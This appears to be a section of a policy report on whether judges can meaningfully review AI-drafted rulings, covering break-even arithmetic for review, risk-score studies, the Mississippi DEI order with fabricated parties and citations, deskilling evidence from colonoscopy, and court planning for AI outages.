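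A judge reviewing an AI tool's output needs a reason to disagree with it, and that is the hardest thing to supply. If the tool is right 19 times out of 20, a careful judge spends most of her checking time confirming that nothing is wrong, and she will be tempted to check less. If the losing side objects, she has a better idea where to look, but a litigant without a lawyer may not be able to raise an objection.

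### How much review has to catch

A simple formula shows how good the reviewers have to be. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real tool. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *c* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. The share of cases that end up wrong after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*c*

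The first term covers the AI's errors that reviewers miss, and the second covers the errors they introduce. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of them leave 20, but they also wrongly reverse 19 of the 950 correct outputs, so 39 cases end up wrong. That is 3.9%, compared with 5% without review. If reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they leave 40 and add the same 19, so the final error rate is 5.9%, which is higher than if the court had issued the AI's drafts without review.

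Human review breaks even when reviewers catch as many errors as they introduce, which happens when *d* = (1 − *e*)*c*/*e*. In this example, the break-even *d* is 38%, but it varies a lot with the quality of the tool.

| AI error rate | Share of errors reviewers must catch to break even, if they wrongly reverse 2% of correct outputs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Impossible: review adds errors even if it catches every one |

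So the better the AI gets, the harder it is to justify review by its effect on accuracy. Reviewers could override only when they have strong grounds, which would lower *c* but probably also lower *d*.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a reviewer who prevents one wrongful detention may do more good than the harm she causes by getting two costs orders wrong. It also assumes that a judge who spots a mistake replaces it with the right answer. That is reasonable when there are only two possible outcomes, such as release or jail, but less so when she has to assess damages.

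### Judges who receive risk scores

Most of the field evidence on how judges respond to a machine's advice concerns risk scores. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that releases rose only slightly and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright studied the same law and found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The Kentucky judges clearly felt free to disagree with the tool, but they weren't necessarily correcting its errors when they did.

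Virginia had a similar experience with a tool it introduced in 2003, which recommended some low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. According to the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's advice. They also found that its influence shrank over time, rather than growing as it would have if judges had become more dependent on it. An offender's age, marital status and job predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while Black offenders tended to get longer sentences than its advice implied.

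Studies like these compare periods or courts that may differ in other ways. Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly chose whether the judge in each of 1,891 cases would see the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor points system. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Judges' error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly between cases with and without the assessment, and this held across race and gender.

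Judges who never see a score also agree with it much of the time, because a long criminal record affects both the score and the judge's decision. The 70% figure alone therefore does not show heavy reliance. The relevant measure is the difference between the two groups, and the trial's estimate of it was informative but not precise. If the cases divided evenly and about 30% of defendants had the outcome in question, the margin of error on a simple difference between the groups would be about four percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed a slight improvement or decline in judges' decisions caused by the score.

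The null result also leaves unclear whether the judges caught the tool's errors. Using data from the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool made more mistakes than the judges. If the advice was poor and the judges' decisions didn't get worse, the judges may have filtered it well or ignored it. The difference would matter a lot if the court later bought a better tool, since judges who ignore all advice would gain nothing from it.

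Pooled results look more favourable to the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). If courts would otherwise jail 30 of every 100 defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 means jailing about 21. That is a substantial reduction, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak.

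Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges do not over-rely on risk scores, and that this should calm fears of automation bias. That seems right so far for points-based scores in American courts. But override rates show only that judges are willing to disagree with a tool. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a judge overrides it in 30 cases chosen at random. Her override rate would reassure an observer worried about rubber-stamping, but on average she corrects six errors and overturns 24 correct outputs, so 38 cases end up wrong instead of 20.

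### Which overrides help

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to separate good overrides from bad ones by studying 62 bail judges. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on the random assignment of cases. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and for most of these judges, the overrides were no better than random. The remaining tenth, perhaps six judges, did better than the algorithm.

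The researchers then searched case reports for facts the algorithm hadn't used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether a defendant was homeless. The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, so the difference seems to lie in how they used it. Six judges are too few to base a training programme on, but the result suggests that reviewers who are given more information also need to be told which facts predict misconduct.

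Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, though their participants are usually members of the public instead of judges. Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court, and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. The advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone because their changes introduced more error than they removed. They couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The advice reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but its effects on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

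The pattern extends beyond courts. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together hurt performance in decision tasks and improved it in tasks that involved creating something. People improved the results when they were better than the AI at the task and worsened them when the AI was better.

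Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This goes further than their finding, which is a loss relative to the AI working alone. If a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy and its reviewers lower that to 90%, the result is five points less accurate than unreviewed AI, but the court may still be better off than before. The survey does undermine the assumption that a person and a machine together must do better than either one alone.

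### From scores to drafts

Only some of these findings carry over to AI-generated drafts. The arithmetic applies to any tool, as does the lesson from Angelova and colleagues that a reviewer's extra information helps only if she weighs it well. The finding that judges don't rely too much on scores is much less likely to carry over.

Judges may be more likely to defer to a draft ruling than to a risk score, partly because rejecting a draft takes more effort. A judge can ignore a score without extra work, since she has to make and explain the bail decision anyway, but rejecting a draft means writing a new ruling, which may take a day. A draft also gives arguments for its outcome, unlike a score. A 1975 study cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A draft may have more in common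 with that recommendation than with a score, because it argues for an outcome.

Experiments on anchoring suggest the same thing. In a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled high chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled low chose about five. If a number everyone knows is meaningless can change a sentence, a reasoned draft probably can too. However, the dice rolls came with no reasons for participants to test and reject, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge resists a draft with a visible flaw.

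Errors are also harder to define in a draft order than in a bail recommendation, which is a single output. An order on summary judgment might contain 60 separate statements about the record and the law. If each had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 45% of orders would still contain at least one false statement. Most of these errors wouldn't change who won. A court that reports its tool's error rate should specify whether it counts false statements or wrong results, because reviewers may be good at catching one but not the other.

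The closest experimental evidence on lawyers' work is *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial of upper-level American law students published in 2025 by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues. The students did six legal tasks with an OpenAI reasoning model, with a legal tool that searched a database, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, but students using the reasoning model submitted more invented material, while those using the database tool submitted about as much as students working without AI. The students could check everything before submitting it, but some hallucinations remained. They were not judges, no client or litigant depended on their work, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The result is better evidence for choosing a tool that searches real authorities than for any particular estimate of *d*.

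### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green, who co-authored the experiments with Chen, argues in a 2022 article quoted by Wilson and colleagues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make things worse. These policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the requirement protects no one and makes a flawed tool easier to defend. An agency that would struggle to justify the tool on its own can point to the official who reviews each output, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

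This could happen in a court. Suppose a court buys a drafting tool that is wrong in 10% of cases and tells critics that a judge reads every draft, but gives judges two hours for files that take 13 hours to read. When someone finds an error, the court says the judge should have caught it. India's draft regulations, which make the officer who uses AI solely accountable for the result, would support that answer even though the court chose both the tool and the workload.

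Wilson and colleagues add that the law can encourage token human involvement. The GDPR's protection covers only solely automated decisions, so an organisation has an incentive to put a person somewhere in the process. They call publicity about such involvement "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

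Defenders of oversight can reply that judges are better placed than most officials to disagree with an AI. Judges are hard to remove from office and are used to hearing a persuasive argument and then its rebuttal, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to point out mistakes. This reply is reasonable for well-funded commercial litigation but weaker for evictions and debt claims, where one side often has no lawyer and the judge has a few minutes for each case.

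Supporters of human review can also say that it has purposes other than catching errors. If a judge has read and considered the employee's testimony, the employee has been heard by someone accountable for the result, even if the judge missed a mistake in the draft. Green's evidence about accuracy doesn't refute this argument. Although this is a reason to have a judge, it doesn't justify giving her an unreliable tool.

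Green wants agencies to show in advance that a tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and not to use the tool if they can't. A third reply to him, that imperfect review is better than none, misses his point because he doesn't propose removing people and leaving the algorithms in place. His claim about human ability is too general, since people do improve on AI in tasks they do better than it does. His demand for evidence still seems right, and courts could meet it. The Los Angeles court, for example, could publish the share of Learned Hand's errors that its judges catch on motions it has already decided.

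### The Mississippi restraining order

Human review has also failed outside experiments, in real rulings. The best-documented failure began on 20 July 2025, when Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a restraining order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors an appeal court later found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that appear nowhere in its text, and cited declarations by four people who may not exist. It also claimed, without evidence, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes.

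In an October 2025 letter responding to Senator Grassley's inquiry, Judge Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers from web sources. According to his account, quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but someone had posted an early draft by mistake, which he called "a lapse in human oversight".

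On that account, the errors got through because the review never took place. The corrected order is more troubling. Both sides had noticed errors in the first order, and two days after it was issued the state's lawyers filed a motion pointing them out. The court replaced the order without explanation and gave the new version the old date. Although everyone involved knew by then that the text was unreliable, the new version still cited a 1974 appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that Mississippi Today looked for and could not find. The posting mistake doesn't explain that citation. It isn't known how carefully anyone checked the replacement, but if a false citation can remain after a correction prompted by false material, routine review could easily miss one too.

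Finding the error did not lead to its removal either. Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate later issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a scornful blog post, quotes the appeal judges as saying in their ruling that the false citation came to light at oral argument. That hearing was on 31 August 2026, 13 months after the newspaper publicly questioned the citation.

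Wingate had also made the errors harder for outsiders to examine. He removed the original order from the public docket and refused the state's request to restore it. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he relied on a rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes. According to Robinson, the appeal judges considered themselves lucky that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion. Otherwise, they would have had to assess the correction without seeing the original order.

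Brewer (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one appeal judge at the August hearing asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision. The same problem arose in Chubut, where nobody could establish how much an AI assistant had contributed to a conviction. Argentina's top court required the defendant to show harm, while the American court was less forgiving.

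The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* on 22 October 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces the court's reasons. The judges thought Wingate would have substantial difficulty setting aside his earlier views, partly because he had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. They also thought that returning the case to him would lower public esteem for the judiciary, and that the benefit of a new judge outweighed the burden of starting again.

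The court removed Wingate from the case both for issuing and defending falsehoods and for serious legal errors in his reasoning, including in the later injunction. Several commentators presented this as a judge losing a case for using AI, and the National Law Review post concludes that nobody should use generative AI in legal work, but the passages of the ruling reproduced there don't forbid AI. The court also suggested that "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law. That is speculation, since Wingate had admitted AI use only in the first draft and a judge can misread precedent without AI. Because the removal rested on both the falsehoods and the legal errors, it doesn't show what would happen to a judge whose AI-assisted order had false citations but sound law.

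The court imposed no sanction on Wingate and didn't decide whether the DEI law is constitutional. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, where the court orders a new judge because of the district court's "extraordinarily grave errors". She didn't join the detailed criticism of Wingate earlier in the opinion.

Under Wingate's new procedure, a second law clerk independently reviews every draft before it reaches him, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so the printing rule should catch a citation like *Cousins* even when the reviewer is tired. It wouldn't have caught the 11 false plaintiffs, because finding them required comparing the draft with the complaint. Both measures give clerks more work, and in the letter as quoted, Wingate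 doesn't commit to reading more himself.

### Failures in four other places

The other rulings involve different people and different gaps in review.

| Ruling | Who used the tool | Check that failed | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, federal court, 2025 | A law school intern | Chambers review, which the draft skipped | A lawyer for the defendants |
| Oklahoma, state court | The judge | His own check of the citations | Not reported |
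| Quebec, arbitration award | Probably the arbitrator | Any check of the authorities before the award | Not reported; a court annulled the award |
| Andhra Pradesh, trial court | The trial judge | Her own check of the citations | The side challenging the order |

ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew his error-filled opinion on the same day that Wingate withdrew his order. Neals told Grassley's inquiry that the intern had used ChatGPT without permission and against chambers policy. The ban failed to keep AI out of the ruling, and because the intern didn't disclose the use, nobody had a special reason to check the research. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* notes that both judges said the rulings had bypassed their chambers'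 usual review. Courts could easily prevent this failure by blocking the filing of any ruling until a named person has recorded that the citations are real.

Human review is a weaker safeguard when the judge is the one using the AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator from the State Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that don't exist. When a clerk drafts an order, a mistake has to get past at least two people. A judge working alone with a chatbot is both author and reviewer, and may be checking citations that already support the conclusion she prefers.

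Arbitrators often work alone too. In the Quebec dispute over care providers, the invented authorities made the award vulnerable. If the arbitrator had instead carelessly misread real ones, the award might have stood, since courts generally don't correct an arbitrator's mistakes of law.

In the Andhra Pradesh case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, the losing side told the state's High Court that the four precedents didn't exist. The judge said she had used an AI tool and believed the citations were genuine. The High Court accepted that she had acted in good faith and upheld her order because it thought she had applied the correct law despite relying on fake authorities. India's Supreme Court, however, considered relying on them misconduct.

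The Indian High Court asked whether the result was right, which matters most to the parties, while the Supreme Court was concerned with how the judge had reached it. If courts forgave every false citation that happened to support a correct result, judges would have little reason to check citations. But reopening a correct ruling also punishes the winning party, who had nothing to do with the tool. Disciplining the judge while leaving a sound order in place would avoid that, provided another court has decided the legal question afresh.

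### Errors that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often AI-assisted rulings are wrong, because nobody knows how many such rulings courts have issued. The cases are also unrepresentative. A false citation is easy to verify and embarrassing enough to make news, but other errors are harder to notice. If a draft omitted the "fresh energy" remark, the result would look like an ordinary ruling against the employee.

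The number of known cases depends on who checks the rulings as well as on how many errors there are. Suppose one court issues 100 rulings with AI errors and outsiders find 10% of them, while another issues 20 and outsiders find half. Both would have ten known cases, although the first made five times as many mistakes. In Mississippi, New Jersey and Andhra Pradesh, people outside the judge's chambers, mostly lawyers whose clients stood to gain, exposed the errors. Courts where few people have lawyers might therefore look more reliable than they are.

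The public rarely learns when review succeeds. A law clerk in the Northwestern survey who tried out an AI memo caught its invented cases before they could reach a ruling, and this is known only because a judge mentioned it in the questionnaire. Published failures are the errors that chambers missed, and they could look the same whether chambers catch 95% of such errors or 20%.

A court could measure its own detection rate by planting errors. It would have the tool draft rulings on motions that judges had already decided, then insert 50 varied mistakes, such as a false citation or a missing piece of testimony, into a small share of the drafts. Judges would then review all the drafts under normal time pressure. If they caught 30 of the 50 mistakes, the estimate of *d* would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from the 38% break-even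 point in the earlier example. The drafts without planted errors would show how often judges changed something that was right. Because judges might read more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested, the court should treat the result as the best its reviewers can do.

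## Whether courts can keep the ability to work without AI

A judge who can no longer work without AI is less able to catch its errors and may be unable to rule when it is down. Judges who rarely research or write unaided get out of practice, and new clerks and lawyers may never learn how. A court that can handle its cases with fewer people because of AI will also be under pressure to employ fewer.

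### Why unused skills fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, considers industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a person watches, ready to take over. An experienced operator can bring such a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched for years becomes a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

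Bainbridge makes a similar argument about thinking. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. If they learn it only in a classroom, they won't understand or remember much of it. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would lack those skills.

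Courts are now at a similar stage. Almost every sitting judge learned to research and write before generative AI existed, so a court that adopts a drafting tool today can rely on skills it no longer teaches. A clerk who joins that court may spend two years checking drafts. In the age discrimination case, the clerk would learn to confirm that each cited page of testimony exists, but might never learn to spot a remark about "fresh energy" in 400 pages of exhibits and see why it matters. Some of these clerks will be judges in twenty years, and the court may not notice until then what they never learned.

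A person who takes over also has to catch up with the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A judge who had read only the tool's summary of a case when the tool failed would need far longer, because she would have to start reading the exhibits. So even a judge who had kept all her skills would be slow at the start of an outage.

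Bainbridge's short paper is an argument based on control-room research. Some of it concerns physical skills and reactions within seconds, and judges rarely have to act that fast. She also separates processes that can be shut down with little loss from those that can't, such as an aircraft in flight. Most civil motions can wait a few weeks without great harm, but a delay that long could do serious harm when the hearing is about whether to keep someone in custody.

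### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Doctors there then worked with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after its arrival, when doctors were still getting used to it.

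The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

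The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and may have seen different patients. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned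 against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

When doctors in the study used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Trials generally show that AI raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues, who adjusted for age and sex, suggest instead that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because exposure to it had made the doctors in the comparison groups worse at detection. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

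A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. Three of them got worse and three got better. The confidence interval makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but still allows a drop to about 23%.

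Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are right, regular use of AI may make people less attentive when they work without it, and their attention may recover once they stop using it. That would be better news for a court facing a long outage than for one whose judges switch between working with and without AI every day.

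### From the clinic to the courtroom

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so there is little evidence even in medicine. The review treats that study as an early signal, and it is even weaker evidence about judges. A doctor has to notice a growth as it passes across a screen, but a judge can reread a transcript, and the lawyers have told her which passages matter. However, the colonoscopy tool only pointed out possible growths while the doctor still did the examination. A tool that researches and drafts a ruling does much more of the work, so judges who rely on it would get less practice than the Polish doctors did.

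The US Federal Aviation Administration acted on this concern in 2013 by advising airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand in suitable conditions, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft from a dangerous situation. The advice was not binding, and it doesn't establish how much practice is enough. Regular practice in easy conditions would suit courts too, but the agency's reasons apply less well to judges because handling an aircraft is partly a physical skill. Airline pilots must also pass recurring simulator tests, and few judges face anything similar after their appointment.

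There is less evidence about lawyers and law students. The randomised trial of law students by Schwarcz and colleagues compared work done with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether using AI makes students worse when they later work alone. Zhou cites a 2025 preprint in which people who wrote practice essays for a college entrance exam with ChatGPT showed less brain activity linked to engagement than those who wrote without AI. Writing an essay is more like drafting a ruling than searching for polyps is, but lower engagement during a task doesn't prove that people lost a skill.

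A study of judges would also need to measure how well they work without AI. Courts have no equivalent of the laboratory test that confirms whether a growth was an adenoma, but they could test judges on old motions. They would count the important facts and authorities each judge finds, much as they would when testing an AI research tool, and record how long each judge takes. If courts did this before introducing a tool and again two years later, they would learn more about judges than they could from any study of doctors. Judges at a similar court without the tool could take the same test, to separate the tool's effect from that of other changes.

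### Twenty judges and a one-month outage

Even if judges lose no skill, a court may still lack the staff to work without AI. For example, a hypothetical court might receive 2,000 new cases a month and have 20 judges, who can each decide 40 cases a month unaided or 105 with AI. With AI, the court can decide 2,100 cases a month, slightly more than it receives. Without AI, it can decide only 800 and would need 50 judges to keep up.

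If the tool fails for a month, the court decides 800 cases and leaves 1,200 undecided. Once the tool is back, the court still receives 2,000 new cases a month and has room for only 100 old ones, so clearing the backlog takes a year. The recovery time depends much more on the court's spare capacity than on how fast its judges work unaided.

| Court | Cases left after a one-month outage | Months to clear them |
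|---|---|---|
| 20 judges, 40 unaided cases each | 1,200 | 12 |
| 20 judges, out of practice, 30 unaided cases each | 1,400 | 14 |
| 20 judges, well practised, 50 unaided cases each | 1,000 | 10 |
| 22 judges, 40 unaided cases each | 1,120 | Under 4 |

Practice matters more for urgent cases. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 monthly cases are urgent, such as detention hearings and requests for protection orders. The court's unaided capacity of 800 covers them, with room for 200 of the other 1,400. But if the judges are out of practice and manage only 30 cases each, they can decide only 600, and any further loss of skill would leave someone in custody waiting for a decision. The same could happen if urgent cases take longer. If each takes 50% longer than the average case, even judges in full practice can decide only about 533 of the 600.

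This court could therefore manage a fallback limited to urgent cases, while one that covers every case would require another 30 judges. But someone has to identify the urgent cases, and if the AI tool normally sorts new cases, that sorting stops when the tool fails. Sorting 2,000 filings by hand at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, more than a month's work for one judge. Clerks could do most of it if they had practised.

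Cases that can wait at first may also become urgent. A wage claim may be routine until the worker is about to lose her home. If 5% of the backlog became urgent each month, the court would have 660 urgent cases in the second month of an outage and 780 in the fourth, which it could still manage. In the fifth month it would have 840, more than it could decide. A plan limited to urgent cases would be adequate for an outage of a few weeks, but not if the vendor withdrew the tool and the court took a year to replace it. By then 14,400 cases would be waiting, and the court would need twelve years to clear them at 100 a month.

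### Ways to stay in practice

Courts could try to keep the ability to work without AI in several ways, some of which maintain people's skills while others maintain only the court's access to files or tools.

| Design | What it preserves | Main cost | Use in courts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random share of AI-free rulings | Research, analysis and drafting in all kinds of cases | More of the judge's time on each selected case | No known example |
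| Deciding before seeing the AI's view | Reading the file and reaching a result | Much of the time AI saves on reading | Quebec's optional checklist includes it; judges using Frankfurt's Frauke rule before assembling the text |
| Timed drills | The ability to switch over, and knowledge of how fast judges really are | A few days' rulings a year | No known drill in unaided judging; India's draft rules would require tests of an emergency protocol |
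| Protected clerk training | The skills of future judges and senior lawyers | Slower work from new clerks | No known programme, though some chambers ban AI altogether |
| Paper procedures | Filing and access to documents | Printing, storage and staff training | Kansas courts worked on paper after the 2023 cyberattack |
| Contracts that allow a change of vendor | Access to an AI tool | A higher price and tests of the replacement | CEPEJ recommends keeping this option; no known switch in mid-use |

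Selecting cases at random stops judges from choosing only easy ones to decide unaided. An unaided ruling takes about as long as 2.6 AI-assisted ones. The court in the example could have time for about 61 unaided rulings a month, or three per judge, which would use all its spare capacity. To have judges decide 5% of cases unaided, it would need a twenty-first judge.

Three cases a month may not be enough to preserve a judge's skills. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, so if AI did cause their decline, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. Having judges work without AI for a few weeks at a time might preserve their skills better than spreading single cases through the year, since the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss once they had stopped using AI. This is a guess based on two studies of another profession,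 but a court could easily test it by assigning half its judges to each schedule.

Judges would also need feedback, because people learn little from practice if they never find out what they missed. After a judge had signed an AI-free order on a motion, the tool could list authorities and testimony that she hadn't mentioned. If she saw that she had missed the "fresh energy" remark, she could correct the order where the rules allow. Practicing on motions the court had already closed would be safer but less realistic.

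Deciding first gives judges practice in every case and protects them from anchoring. But it doesn't keep them in practice at drafting, or at research if the tool has already found the authorities. It can also take a lot of time. If reading the file first cut each judge's output from 105 cases a month to 80, the court in the example would need 25 judges. The court could limit the rule to cases where the two sides dispute the facts, and let judges use AI from the start on the rest.

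Drills take less of a court's time. With 20 working days in a month, the example court decides 105 cases a day, so four drill days a year would use the time needed for 420 rulings, about a third of its spare capacity. Bainbridge recommends that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator, which can be very basic unless they need to learn fast, accurate reactions. For judges, a set of closed motions and a legal database with its AI features switched off would be enough. Bainbridge also warns that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. A court might, for example, hold one drill with no AI and another in which the AI works but gives outdated law.

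A drill would also show whether judges can decide 40 cases a month without AI. The court's plan for an outage depends on that number, and without a drill the court would probably be relying on figures from before it had AI.

### Clerks who learn with AI

The medical evidence doesn't clearly support having new clerks learn without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. In the Norwegian trial, seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The difference between the periods before and after AI almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. So AI didn't clearly teach them anything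 lasting, but there was no sign that it harmed their skills. However, some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and the more than a year of ordinary experience they had gained in the meantime could have hidden a loss of skill.

These tools show a trainee something on the screen, but she still has to decide what it is. A clerk who receives a finished memo has less to work out. Protected training should therefore restrict AI drafts before other kinds of AI help. A court could have new clerks write their memos unaided for the first six months, then let them use AI to look for what they had missed. They would be slower but would get the practice and feedback that Bainbridge considers essential. The judge would also learn what each clerk can do alone.

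CEPEJ's advice on training concentrates on using AI well, including how to write prompts and recognise a model's limits. CEPEJ also wants judges to be able to switch efficiently between AI and traditional sources such as case-law databases. This comes close to requiring practice, but CEPEJ doesn't specify how much practice judges need or how a court should check that they can make the switch.

### Paper and replacement tools

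Paper procedures and vendor contracts can keep a court running, but they don't maintain anyone's skills. Paper procedures worked in Kansas because the judges still knew how to analyse a case. Such procedures should also include a way to look up case law without the AI tool, such as a separate database subscription or a library.

A replacement tool can shorten an outage. If the example court could switch vendors in a week instead of a month, it would leave about 300 cases undecided instead of 1,200, and could clear them in three months. CEPEJ recommends that courts stay able to change AI providers without losing functionality, but the terms it lists for AI contracts don't include notice before a vendor withdraws a product or help with moving to another. The court should add both, and test the replacement before an outage. Otherwise it might have to choose between an untested tool and none.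 A reliable replacement would make outages rarer, which is good for litigants but gives judges even less practice working without AI. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industry, where the automated systems that need human help least often may require the most operator training.

### Paying for skill that nobody sees

A court's rulings may not show whether its judges could work without AI. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) builds on this idea in a mathematical model of contract penalties for firms that promise clients a competent human behind their AI-assisted work. Bauer assumes that clients can't see the human's competence in the product, that it decays when the AI is good, and that firms don't maintain it unless clients pay for it. He also argues that records showing a firm assigned and trained someone to oversee the AI are poor evidence that the person can oversee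 it.

The model's conclusions about penalties don't apply to courts, because litigants can't choose a court with better-trained judges. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, also based his figures on legal sources and his own earlier paper, and doesn't test his assumptions against data on human skill. But his worry that skill is hard to see applies to public budgets. A finance ministry can count rulings per judge, and by that measure practice looks like waste. If a court published the results of its drills, it could use them as evidence of skill when the ministry proposed cutting posts.

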